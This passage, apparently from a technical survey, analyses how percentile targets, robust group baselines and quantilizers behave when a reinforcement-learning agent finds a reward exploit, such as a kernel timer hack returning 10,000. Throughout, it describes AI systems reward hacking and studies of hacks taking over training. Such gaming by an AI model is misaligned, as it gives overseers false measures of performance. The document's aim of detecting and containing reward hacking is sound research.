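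Trimming does more harm when the extreme return is real. In the earlier case, one kernel problem in 500 lets any honest kernel run 300 times as fast, so the true 99.9th percentile is 300. If one of these problems turns up in the window, its return has a probability of about 0.002 under the fitted tail, so the test discards it and the estimate stays at 31.6. Without trimming, the estimate would have risen to about 72, which is still far too low but closer to the true value. The test would also discard the apparently legitimate speedup of 1,062 in *CompoundingKernel*, which has a probability of about 0.0004.

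### What to do with a flagged return

A flagged return doesn't fit the tail below it, but that doesn't prove it was hacked. The probability of 0.00002 for the return of 10,000 is the chance that clean Pareto returns would leave a gap that wide. The chance that the return was hacked also depends on how common hacks are and what returns they produce.

The assumed tail may also be wrong. Wheatley and Sornette ran their tests on samples of 30 values with no outliers, drawn from a distribution with a somewhat heavier tail than the tests assumed. The tests should have raised false alarms in 10 per cent of samples but raised them in 30 to 50 per cent. A direct comparison of the two distributions would have missed the difference about half the time.

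Even a true outlier may be worth keeping. Wheatley and Sornette call an extreme event with its own cause a "Dragon King", and give Paris as an example. Paris is too large to fit the pattern of other French cities, but nobody could explain France's history without it. A new kernel design that runs hundreds of times faster than earlier ones could be an outlier in the same sense.

The designer therefore has to find out where a flagged return came from, as researchers did with the Condroz samples. For a kernel, that means reading the code and comparing the speedup with what the hardware allows. If the return is a hack, the designer should delete it and apply the ordinary Hill estimator to the rest; otherwise, the return should stay in the estimate. The trimmed Hill estimator is most useful before the designer knows whether the return is a hack, because its result doesn't depend on how large the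 suspect return is.

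## Median and percentile baselines in small groups of responses

A window of 100 episodes is large for language model training. The usual method there is to sample perhaps eight or sixteen responses to one prompt, such as a kernel problem, and compare each response's reward with those of the rest of the group. Because this compares only responses to the same prompt, a hard problem doesn't make every answer to it look bad.

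The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each response an advantage,

A(i) = (reward of response i − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of four attempts at a maths question that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. The group mean is the baseline, and it replaces the separate network that older methods train to predict how well the model will do.

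### One extreme reward in a group

Suppose eight kernels for one problem return 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.1 and 3.0, which is a typical clean group in the running example. The best kernel gets an advantage of 2.23, and the kernel that returned 1.1 gets −0.82. If the first kernel had instead used the exploit and returned 10,000, the mean would be 1,251 and the standard deviation 3,307. The hacked kernel would get an advantage of 2.65 and all seven clean kernels would get about −0.38. The gap between the kernels that returned 3.0 and 1.1 would shrink from 3.1 to 0.0006, so training would discourage both almost equally.

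*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in any group. Adding a large amount Δ to one of G rewards moves the mean by Δ/G and raises the standard deviation to about Δ√(G−1)/G. The outlier's advantage therefore tends to √(G−1), and every other response's advantage tends to −1/√(G−1). For G = 8 these are 2.65 and −0.38, and for G = 16 they are 3.87 and −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation caps the weight of a hack, but only by erasing the differences among the clean responses. An outlier much smaller than 10,000 also erases most of these differences. A return of 30, hacked or honest, would cut the gap from 3.1 to 0.2.

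Li, Tian and colleagues show that subtracting the median isn't enough, even though one hack barely moves it. If the baseline stays fixed as the outlier grows, a fixed divisor lets the outlier's advantage grow without limit, while a divisor that grows with the outlier shrinks the clean advantages to zero.

Their method, RoVR, therefore also transforms the residual u, the reward minus the baseline, before dividing:

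χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²).

This is close to u when u is small, and its absolute value never exceeds κ. The divisor is the root mean square of the transformed residuals. The table shows the results of applying each approach to the group of eight, with κ = 1 and the ordinary median as the robust baseline.

| Baseline and divisor | Hack of 10,000 | Honest 3.0 | Honest 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard deviation (clean group) | – | 2.23 | −0.82 |
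| Mean, standard deviation | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Median, root mean square distance from it | 2.83 | 0.0004 | −0.0001 |
| Median, median distance from it | about 22,000 | 3.1 | −1.1 |
| Median, bounded residuals | 1.86 | 1.52 | −0.83 |

Bounding the residual restores most of the contrast between good and bad legitimate kernels. Clipping the finished advantages, as in *CUDA-L1*, can't do this. Even with the bound, the hack has the largest advantage in the group, so training reinforces it. The bound also compresses large legitimate returns, so with κ = 1, a return of 12 would count as 0.995 and the hack as 1.

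### Tests with contaminated rewards

Li, Tian and colleagues tested this on 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses to maths problems, scored by a reward model. They shifted one reward in each group up or down by up to 16 standard deviations of the whole set of rewards. Because rewards vary much less within a group than across the whole set, the largest shift was more than 100 times the typical spread within a group.

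| Method, largest shift | Growth of the divisor | Share of clean contrast kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.4 times | 3.6 per cent |
| Robust baseline only | 28.2 times | 3.5 per cent |
| Robust baseline and bounded residuals | 1.9 times | 52 per cent |

The robust baseline moved by only 0.06 standard deviations, while the mean moved by 1, but this made no difference to the contrast, as the theory predicts. With a shift of 4 standard deviations, the standard method kept 14.5 per cent of the contrast and the bounded version kept 53 per cent. The bounded version still lost about half because κ was 1, roughly six times the typical spread within a group, so even a bounded outlier was far from the rest. A smaller κ would keep more contrast but flatten more of the genuine differences.

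Nobody retrained a model on these altered rewards. In training without deliberate contamination, the full method beat the GRPO variant it builds on in all 20 combinations of model, reward and maths benchmark, with average gains of 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points. Much of this improvement came from a separate component that makes the method less sensitive to unusual tokens. In the one setting where Li, Tian and colleagues tested the parts separately, the reward component alone added 1.0 point. Two-thirds of that came from the AIME 2025 competition, where the gain was 3.3 points, or one problem in 30.

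Small groups also limit how much protection is possible. RoVR can split a group into blocks, but to tolerate q ruined blocks plus s bad rewards in each of the others, it needs at least (2q + 1)(2s + 1) responses, which is nine when q and s are both 1.

### A median baseline for very small groups

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) uses a median for a different reason. Some researchers have enough compute for only two or four responses per prompt, and the mean of so few is noisy. One very high score can pull the group mean above a response that beats the model's usual standard, and training then discourages that response. Kim calls this a sign flip. Kim measured flips against a baseline computed from 128 responses and found that they were most common in groups of two and four, and that using the median made them rarer. Flips also appear to harm training, since accuracy fell steadily as Kim deliberately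 reversed a larger share of the advantages.

MC-GRPO samples G + 1 responses for each group instead of G. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's median reward from the response's reward and dividing by the median absolute deviation. When G + 1 is odd, the median is the reward of one of the responses, so that response has an advantage of zero. MC-GRPO drops it and uses the remaining G responses for the update.

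| Responses used per prompt | GRPO | GRPO with one extra response | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| 8 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 84.6 |

These are percentage accuracies for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The middle column is a control that samples the extra response but keeps the mean, and its results suggest that the gain comes from the median itself. The comparison for groups of two is less certain because Kim gives the number of sampled responses for that MC-GRPO run as three in one place and four in another. Across all five pairs of model and dataset, the gains were 1.4 to 4.6 points with two responses and 2.2 to 2.7 with four. Training took 6 to 26 per cent longer, a range that also includes groups of eight.

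All the rewards came from automatic checks of maths answers and never exceeded 3. Kim says it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to noisier rewards, and kernel speedups would be a much harder test. Outliers don't affect MC-GRPO's divisor, so its advantages behave like those in the table row where the hack gets about 22,000. Trainers often cap the size of an update, but a cap shrinks every response's contribution by the same factor, so the hack would still supply nearly all of the update.

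A median also fails when most of the responses in a group are hacks. If hacks were independent, the 32.8 per cent hacked share in *CUDA-L1* would produce a hacked majority in 25 per cent of groups of three and about 14 per cent of groups of nine. But hacks probably cluster on the problems where the exploit works, and on those problems the median would usually be a hacked return.

Higher percentiles are even more vulnerable to hacks than the median. By the nearest-rank rule, the 90th percentile of eight returns is the largest one. A single hack with the largest return therefore sets the baseline and gets an advantage of zero, while every honest response gets a negative advantage. In a group of 16, the 90th percentile is the second-largest return, so a single hack does not set the baseline.

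A relative baseline can reinforce bad responses even without hacks. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that a failed response gets a positive advantage whenever the rest of the group did worse, which is common early in training and on hard tasks. It therefore keeps the baseline from falling below a minimum acceptable reward. A median baseline needs such a floor at least as much, because when all the rewards differ, about half of the responses get a positive advantage, however poor the group is.

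### Rewards of 0 or 1

Many tasks have only two outcomes, such as passing or failing a set of tests, with rewards of 1 and 0. If a share s of the group succeeds, a share 1 − s of the rewards are 0. The percentile at p is therefore 0 if s is at most 1 − p, and 1 if s is higher. The median jumps from 0 to 1 when the success rate rises above 50 per cent, and the 90th percentile jumps when it rises above 10 per cent.

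A hacked success has a reward of 1, like any other success. There is no extreme value to trim and no tail to fit, so none of the methods for handling outliers can help. The hack can still dominate its group. If it is the only success among eight responses, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38, the same values the group would approach if a single outlier's reward grew without limit.

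The two-valued reward also makes MC-GRPO's divisor, the median distance from the median reward, zero in every odd-sized group, because more than half of the rewards equal the median. The advantages then depend on the small constant that Kim adds to avoid dividing by zero. The gains don't seem to rely on this, since a version without any division also improved by 3.2 to 6.2 points in groups of two.

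*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the jump on purpose. It replaces the group mean with a percentile, by default the 40th, and still divides by the standard deviation. On a prompt with a success rate of 60 per cent or less, the baseline is 0, so successes get positive advantages and failures get zero. On an easier prompt, the baseline is 1, so failures get negative advantages and successes get zero. About 80 per cent of all responses get an advantage of zero.

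They do this to control entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. If entropy falls too far, the model stops exploring, and if it rises too far, its choices become mostly noise. In their runs with a mean baseline, entropy surged early and accuracy later levelled off. Most of the surge came from responses with negative advantages. They prove that, for a small update to a simplified policy, a higher baseline always makes the change in entropy more positive. A baseline of 0 on hard prompts therefore restrains entropy as much as any baseline between 0 and 1 can, and a baseline of 1 on easy prompts does the most to keep it up. They suggest setting the baseline at the 40th percentile when entropy is too high and the 60th when it is too low.

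Changing the baseline improved accuracy in ten of twelve comparisons across four training recipes and three competitions. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where an 8-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 39.7 to 48.2 per cent. Some of the other gains were very small, and in the remaining two comparisons accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) object that with a percentile baseline, a model learns only from successes on hard prompts and only from failures on easy ones. They make the same criticism of MC-GRPO, which switches abruptly between the two at a success rate of one half. In their experiments, giving successes more weight made entropy collapse, and giving failures more weight inflated it. They recommend starting with the two in balance and favouring failures only if entropy falls too far.

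The two groups largely agree about which responses raise entropy and which lower it. They disagree about whether training on each prompt should use only the correct responses or only the incorrect ones, and the evidence is mixed. Subtracting a constant baseline changes an update's noise and side effects but not its average direction, so in theory the choice of baseline should matter less in large batches. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the group mean with a fixed 0 or a fixed 1 when training on science questions, and both did about as well as the mean. But when Decugis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a baseline of 0 on every prompt, it solved 29.4 per cent of competitive programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 37.4 per cent for the group mean. Neither experiment used a baseline that switches with difficulty,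 so neither tests Wu and colleagues' method directly.

The median's switch from 0 to 1 is awkwardly placed if the agent may have found an exploit. On easy prompts, hacked successes get no reinforcement, which is better than using the group mean. On hard prompts, they get slightly more than under GRPO (an advantage of 3.02 instead of 2.65 for a lone success among eight), and *Kevin* and Rogero report that models tend to hack on hard prompts. If five of the eight responses use the exploit and the other three are honest failures, the baseline is 1 and training penalises only the honest responses.

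### Giving rare high rewards more weight

A robust baseline treats an unusually high reward as a likely error, whereas *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* assumes that a rare high reward is the most valuable one in the group. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ordinary objective, the mean reward, equals the average of P(reward > t) over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. The paper's method, TailRL, maximises the average of log P(reward > t) instead. The derivative of log P is 1/P, so a threshold that the model passes once in 100 attempts gets 100 times the weight of one it always passes.

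In a group of N responses, the method shares one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the responses that exceed it. If we sort the rewards from smallest to largest, the weights are

w(i) = w(i−1) + [r(i) − r(i−1)] / (N − i + 1),

starting from w(0) = r(0) = 0. The advantage is the weight minus the group's average weight. In the clean group of eight kernels, subtracting the mean from the returns gives the best kernel 71 per cent of the total positive advantage, and TailRL gives it 90 per cent. Petersen and colleagues' risk-seeking method also favours the top of the distribution, but the user has to choose how large a share of it to keep. TailRL has no such setting.

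The argument for TailRL is that two models with the same mean reward can differ greatly in how often they produce excellent answers. This matters when a user can sample many answers and keep the best. It also matters during training, because once excellent answers become rare enough, the model seldom samples them and has little chance to learn from them. The paper proves that TailRL's gradient is the sum, over every k, of the gradient for the best of k samples multiplied by 1/k, so it doesn't favour one particular number of samples.

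Its experiment on code optimisation is close to the running example. A 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote slow C++ programs and earned the speedup as its reward, or zero if the rewrite was incorrect. At first, 74.4 per cent of its rewrites were incorrect and only 2.1 per cent were both correct and faster. Copying the input unchanged reliably earned a reward of 1. With GRPO and a similar method, the model learned to copy, with more than 98 per cent of programs correct and a mean reward just under 1. With TailRL, it produced more incorrect programs, but its mean reward reached 2.92. On new problems, the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a speedup of 7.7 times with TailRL and 0.98 times with GRPO.

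TailRL helped most when good results were rare. In a maze task, it learned from starting models that found the shortest path only once in 10,000 attempts, while GRPO did not learn reliably from them. When the starting models were better, the methods performed about equally well.

An exploit is also a rare high reward at first. In the group with the hack, TailRL weights the return of 10,000 about 11,900 times as heavily as the honest 3.0, although the return is only 3,333 times as large. With rewards of 0 or 1, TailRL gives a lone success among eight responses seven times the advantage of a success in a group where half succeed, compared with 2.65 times under GRPO. The code experiment ran its programs in a simulator and measured speedup in simulated time, mainly to avoid timing noise. This probably also blocked the kind of timer exploit found in *CUDA-L1*, so the 7.7 is more likely to reflect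 real speedups than a similar figure from an ordinary clock.

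## When the target stays stable after an exploit is found

So far we have treated the hacked share as fixed. In training it changes, because the target affects the agent's behavior and the resulting returns determine the next target. Whether this loop stabilizes depends more on how the agent uses the target than on how accurately it estimates the percentile.

Models below without a cited source are simple derivations, not published results. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that the exploit always returns 10,000 and keeps working, and that clean returns still follow the running example's Pareto distribution.

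### Targets that rise without hacking

A target set at a percentile of past returns can keep rising even if no episode is hacked, because each success raises the next target. Suppose the agent controls its returns well enough that, given a target T, it earns T multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If each new target is the 90th percentile of the previous window's returns, the next target is 1.14T, and after ten windows the target is 3.6 times its starting value. If each new target were the median instead, it would stay at its starting value.

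A target above the agent's typical return is useful while the agent can still improve. But if honest work typically earns no more than some level M, the target stops rising at 1.14 × M, and the agent misses it in nine out of ten attempts. Rogero's survey reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, so even an accurate percentile of honest returns could push an agent towards an exploit.

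Copying good episodes raises the target faster. Suppose resubmitting a kernel always gives the same return, and the agent replaces its policy with the top tenth of its record. The 90th percentile of the new returns is then the 99th percentile of the original returns, and one round later it is the 99.9th. With a very large record, the target goes from 3.16 to 10 and then to 31.6. In a window of 100 with no new discoveries, it goes from about 3 to about 8 and then stops at the largest return, about 12.

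*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that a generative model retrained on its own selected outputs converges on those with the highest reward, and that the variance of the reward collapses. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the analysis to noisier selection, provided the model starts with some chance of producing a maximum-reward output. If the exploit has the highest recorded reward, finding it once by accident meets that condition.

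### Aiming at a stated return

Suppose the agent aims for a return as close as possible to X(90) and recomputes X(90) after every 100 episodes. It has no reason to repeat a hack that returns 10,000, so assume it hacks only by accident while exploring, in 5 per cent of episodes.

An ordinary window contains about five hacks, and the target is a little over 4. The target breaks if a window contains eleven or more hacks, which happens with probability 1.15 per cent. Over 100 separate windows, the chance of at least one break is 68 per cent. The chance of a break is very sensitive to the rate of accidental hacking. It is about 6 in a million per window at a rate of 2 per cent, compared with the 18 per cent found earlier for a rate of 8 per cent.

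A target corrupted by an exploit sustains itself. The agent now has to reach a return of 10,000, and its record contains at least eleven examples of how to do it. If it follows them, nearly every episode in the next window is hacked and the target is 10,000 again. The agent is still matching a percentile of its own returns, as its designers asked.

With a window of 1,000 and the same 5 per cent of accidental hacks, the chance of a break is less than one in a billion. But a larger window slows recovery if the target does break for some other reason and someone then repairs the scoring code. An agent with a window of 100 hacked returns needs 90 clean episodes before X(90) is a clean return again. With a window of 1,000 it needs 900, and throughout that time it is trying to reach a return it can no longer achieve. The designer can shorten the recovery by deleting the hacked returns, or avoid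 the problem by delaying any large rise in the target until someone has checked the returns that caused it.

Aiming for a particular return gives much less protection against small exploits. If an exploit always returns 4 and the target is 3.16, the exploit misses by 0.84, while honest work misses by 1.8 on average, so the exploit is the better way to hit the target. Once the agent uses it in most episodes, X(90) stays at 4, and the target is stable even though it is a percentile of hacked returns.

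### Moving the target in small steps

A designer can limit how far a few episodes move the target by giving up the window altogether. After each return R, the tracker updates the target q by

q ← q + s(p − 1{R ≤ q}),

where s is a fixed step size and 1{R ≤ q} is 1 if the return is at or below the target and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the target rises by 0.09 after a return above it and falls by 0.01 after any other return. These movements balance when one return in ten is above the target, so q settles around the 90th percentile. A return of 10,000 moves it no further than a return of 5.

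A moving average of batch percentiles looks similar but has no such limit. Suppose the agent computes X(90) for each batch of 100 episodes and sets the new target to 99 per cent of the old one plus 1 per cent of X(90). DreamerV3 uses the same weights to smooth its percentile range. One broken batch then raises the target by 100, or by 10 million if the exploit returned a billion.

The table starts each rule at 3.16 and assumes that the hacks fall within one batch.

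| Rule | Target after 11 hacks in a row | Target after 100 hacks in a row | Clean episodes needed to bring it from there to about 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X(90) of the last 100 returns | 10,000 | 10,000 | 95 |
| Moving average of batch percentiles | about 103 | about 103 | about 46,000 |
| Tracker with a fixed step of 0.1 | about 4.2 | about 12 | about 1,000 |

For an agent that aims at a stated return, the tracker removes the danger of an unlucky window. Eleven hacks instead of the usual five raise the target by at most 0.6, which gives the agent no reason to use the exploit. But if hacks stay above 10 per cent of episodes, the target keeps rising. At 15 per cent, it eventually rises by about 0.005 per episode, or 50 in 10,000 episodes, which is slow enough for someone to notice, unlike a sudden jump to 10,000.

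Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, use this tracker to set the width of forecast intervals. They prove that if every value lies between −b and b, then over T steps the share of values above the target differs from 1 − p by at most

(b + s)/(sT).

This guarantee holds for any sequence of values, even one chosen by an adversary. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar bound for steps that shrink over time. But the guarantee concerns recorded returns, so a tracker that follows an exploiting agent up to 10,000 satisfies it. It also takes effect slowly. With b = 10,000 and s = 0.1, it takes about 10 million episodes to guarantee that the share is within one percentage point of 10 per cent. The same slowness protects the target from a short burst of hacks.

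The step size must not depend on extreme returns. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to a tenth of the highest value in a recent window, which works well for their forecasts. In the running example, one hack would make the step 1,000 and raise the target by 900. Tracking the logarithm of the return also weakens the protection, because each step then multiplies the target instead of adding to it. With s = 0.1, about 90 consecutive hacks would raise the target from 3.16 to 10,000.

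### Copying everything above the target

An agent that copies the episodes above its target has a more serious problem. Suppose it replaces its policy with the top share 1 − p of its record, hacks outrank clean returns, and copying an exploit reproduces it. In each round the hacked share becomes

h/(1 − p),

up to a maximum of 100 per cent. With p = 0.9, this gives the earlier rise from 1 per cent to 10 and then 100. A lower percentile only slows this down. With p = 0.5 the share doubles each round, so it takes seven rounds instead of two.

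A better estimator doesn't help, because the hacks enter through the episodes the agent copies. Even if the agent copies everything above the true clean percentile, 3.16, hacks pass ten times as often as clean episodes, so the odds of hacking increase tenfold each round. The hacked share stops growing only if honest successes are as repeatable as hacks, in which case every copied episode passes the fixed threshold after the first round.

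| What the agent copies | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of its latest record | 1 per cent | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Everything above 3.16, honest returns vary by luck | 1 per cent | 9 | 50 | 91 |
| Everything above 3.16, honest returns repeat exactly | 1 per cent | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Comparing the first and last rows shows the effect of a moving target. When honest work is repeatable, good work and hacks both pass a fixed threshold, but a moving percentile rises until only the hacks are above it.

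The growth formula also depends on hacks ranking first. If only a share a of the hacks lands in the top tenth, the hacked share goes from h to ah/0.1, so it grows only if a is above 10 per cent. This could explain why experiments on selection disagree. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) used rejection fine-tuning, in which a model generates answers and trains on the ones that earned a reward. A 3-billion-parameter model's true accuracy on maths problems was 5.7 per cent when it trained with a loophole in the prompts and 48.4 per cent without it.

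*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found no such growth. It took models that already tended to misbehave, selected their best answers with a separate reward model, and fine-tuned the models on those answers. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs. The average change across all 20 was a fall of 6.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.263). The reward model may not have ranked the hacks highly, in which case the growth formula would predict a fall.

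*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of hacking during training. It covers 325 runs in which language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters were trained on LeetCode programming problems with two known loopholes. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. Hacks that were rare at first often became common enough to reach this threshold, but models that hacked more at the start did not always reach it sooner. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem all affected the onset, and repeated runs with the same settings reached the threshold at different times.

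In the copying model, a higher initial share can never delay the takeover, so the model leaves something out. Deng and colleagues use a richer one. For each problem it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, which we can write as a vector S. In simplified form,

next S ∝ α × S + β,

where α and β depend on the responses the model has just produced. The copying formula is a special case in which α is 1/(1 − p) for hacks and β is zero. The second term allows a hack on one problem to make hacks on other problems more likely.

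They fitted this model to ten runs of the smaller language model and used it to predict eight training set-ups for the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent. They also used it to choose an order of problems that delayed the onset by 96.6 per cent. Hacking tended to take over sooner when the problems went from easy to hard, and when the language model produced more responses per problem. The second effect may be partly arithmetic. If 1 per cent of responses are hacks, a group of 16 has a 15 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47 per cent chance.

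### Percentile baselines

A baseline affects the loop less than a threshold does, because subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of the update. If an agent has two behaviours, honest work and the exploit, the exploit becomes more frequent as long as its average return is higher, whatever the baseline. Dividing by a percentile range, as DreamerV3 does, changes only how fast this happens. Once the agent almost always uses the exploit, the baseline is 10,000. Hacked episodes then have an advantage of zero, and a rare honest episode has an advantage of about −9,998.

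*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent, describes SPEAR, a method that uses a moving median as a baseline. SPEAR stores the average rewards of recent groups of responses, usually 10,240 entries, and replays an old episode only if its reward beat both its own group's average and the median of the stored averages. The team chose the median because a single outlier has a bounded effect on it, but found that storing too many averages made it lag behind the model's current ability. Adding SPEAR to GRPO raised a small model's success rate by 16.1 percentage points on simulated household tasks and by 20.7 on simulated online shopping.

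An undetected hack that earns a reward of 10,000 would still have an enormous advantage, as with other median baselines that use the full reward. The team ran into a mild form of reward hacking when it rewarded the model for using tools. The model made so many tool calls that it ran out of room for its final answer, and accuracy fell. To fix this, the team phased out the tool reward during training.

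Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general condition for when training favours hacks. Their checker gives every response a reward of 1 or 0 and never rejects a correct one, but it accepts some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let G, H and N be the average directions in which to change the model to make correct, hacked and rejected responses more likely. If w is the share of accepted responses that are hacks, then w grows exactly when

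(H − G) · (G − N) + w‖H − G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with w if the directions stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself. But the first term can be negative and large enough to reverse the growth. A model whose honest skills improve quickly enough could therefore stop using a hack, which the two-behaviour model doesn't allow.

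### Removing hacks from the training data

Since copying is what spreads the exploit, discarding the largest returns from the training data helps more than discarding them from the estimate. Suppose the agent drops the top 2 per cent of its record and copies the top tenth of the rest. If hacks rank first, the next hacked share is

(h − 0.02)/0.098,

or zero if h is below 2 per cent. The share stays the same at h = 2.2 per cent, which is the edge of a safe region. Starting from 2.1 per cent, it falls to 1 per cent and then to zero. Starting from 2.3 per cent, it rises to 3, 11 and 90 per cent, and then to 100.

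The safe region is much less secure when the window is small. If the agent hacks by accident in 1 per cent of episodes, about 8 per cent of windows of 100 episodes contain three or more hacks. Dropping the top two episodes from such a window leaves at least one hack among the ten that the agent copies, and the exploit usually takes over within a few rounds. Fewer than one in 500 windows of 1,000 episodes contain more than the 20 hacks that the rule removes. The rule also discards the best 2 per cent of honest episodes in every round, so the agent never learns from honest returns above about 7.

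Another option is to mix in old data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes earlier work in which adding real data to every round of retraining kept a generative model close to its original distribution. We can add this to the copying model. If a share m of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference record with hacked share h₀, and the rest comes from the top 1 − p of the latest record, the next hacked share is

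m × h₀ + (1 − m) × h/(1 − p).

The hacked share settles at a low value only if m is greater than p. For an agent that copies its top tenth, more than 90 per cent of the data would have to come from the reference record. With m = 0.95 and h₀ = 1 per cent, the hacked share settles at 1.9 per cent. With m = 0.5, it rises to just over 50 per cent. Mixing always keeps some honest work in the data, but keeping hacks rare requires so much old data that the agent would learn slowly.

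With both methods, the designer has to guess which returns are hacked. Moya and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in their setting. A training record of responses and rewards looks the same whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong, so no monitor using only the record can distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers. Returns of different sizes can contain more information than ones and zeros, but using it requires an assumption about what hacked returns look like; discarding the top 2 per cent, for example, assumes that they are the largest.

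Their solution is to audit some of the accepted responses for correctness. A correction based on these audits makes hacks less likely and correct answers more likely, if it is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the flawed reward. In their language model experiment, the reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* instead filters the training data automatically, using the changes each response would make to the model. Of the responses it kept, 88 per cent passed tests designed to expose hacks, compared with 71 per cent for a rival filter.

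### Quantilizers

The loop disappears if the percentile comes from a fixed reference instead of the agent's own recent behaviour. Taylor's quantilizer works this way. It samples from the top fraction ε of the reference actions, so it chooses each action at most 1/ε times as often as that action appears in the reference.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when this gives a useful guarantee. True performance is the recorded reward U plus a hidden part I that the designers left out. If the hidden part is never positive, and averages no worse than −k over the reference actions, then

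average true performance ≥ average of U − k/ε.

In the running example, suppose honest kernels have repeatable returns, the exploit makes up 1 per cent of the reference, and a hacked kernel is worth nothing. Then k is 100. The bound is exact for these values of ε because all the false reward lies at the very top.

| Share ε chosen from | Hacked share of choices | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
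| 100 per cent (plain imitation) | 1 per cent | 1.98 |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 5.97 |
| 2 per cent | 50 per cent | 9.95 |
| 1 per cent | 100 per cent | 0 |

The best value of ε is close to the worst. If the hacked share were 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, choosing from the top 2 per cent would yield nothing, while choosing from the top 10 per cent would still yield 5.6. A designer who doesn't know the hacked share should therefore avoid a very small ε. Updating the reference after each round is just as dangerous, because it turns the quantilizer into the agent that copies its own top tenth.

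The guarantee depends on the hidden part having an upper limit. If it can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, Carey proves that either plain imitation or full optimisation has the better guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of making progress. Another rewarded a car for being far to the right, which encouraged it to stay on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. The third was a pinball game in which players can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat agents trained to maximise the flawed reward on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, when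 they copied the top 1 per cent. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, even though pinball was the one task where the guarantee applied. Copying fewer demonstrations leaves less data to learn from, and the guarantee doesn't account for errors in learning.

*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) takes a similar approach and describes the percentile as a way to control how much data remains. At 0.9, about 10 per cent remains. The paper argues that the method is safe because the agent only imitates actions in the dataset, but this would not exclude an exploit that appears in the data.

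### Cutting off the upper end

One option is to exclude the very top as well, so that the agent picks between, say, the 90th and 99th percentiles. In the running example, this removes every hack and raises the average true return from 5.97 to 6.63. If the reference contained no hacks, the same rule would lower the average from 6.32 to 4.81, because it would discard the best kernels.

The usual objection to excluding the top 1% of actions is that a quantilizer's guarantee comes from limiting how much more often it chooses any action than the base distribution does, without assuming which actions are harmful. The harmful ones could just as easily lie between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Excluding the top 1% raises the limit for the remaining actions from 10 to 11.1 times, which makes the worst case worse, and it also lowers the recorded reward. A cut-off makes sense only if the designer has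 reason to think the problems are concentrated at the top, which is plausible for a broken timer but not for a kernel that gains a little speed by using lower precision.

A related proposal is to always take the action at the 99th percentile. This removes the limit entirely, because the agent would choose that one action every time. Even a good cut-off may not work for long tasks, because a hundred successive actions, each at the 99th percentile, can add up to a course of action that the reference would almost never take.

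*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a less aggressive alternative to always picking the top-scoring of n answers (best-of-n). In one experiment, the reward model was wrong only about the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. From around n = 50, the alternative gave about 10 per cent more true reward. The experiment didn't update the model that wrote the answers, so it supports caution about the upper tail but doesn't test the loop.

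### Ranks under a fixed policy

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) trains language models using a fixed reference. It samples several answers to each prompt from the starting model, then replaces a new answer's reward with its rank, the share of those reference answers that scored no higher. A hacked return of 10,000 and an honest return that beats every reference answer both have a rank of 1.

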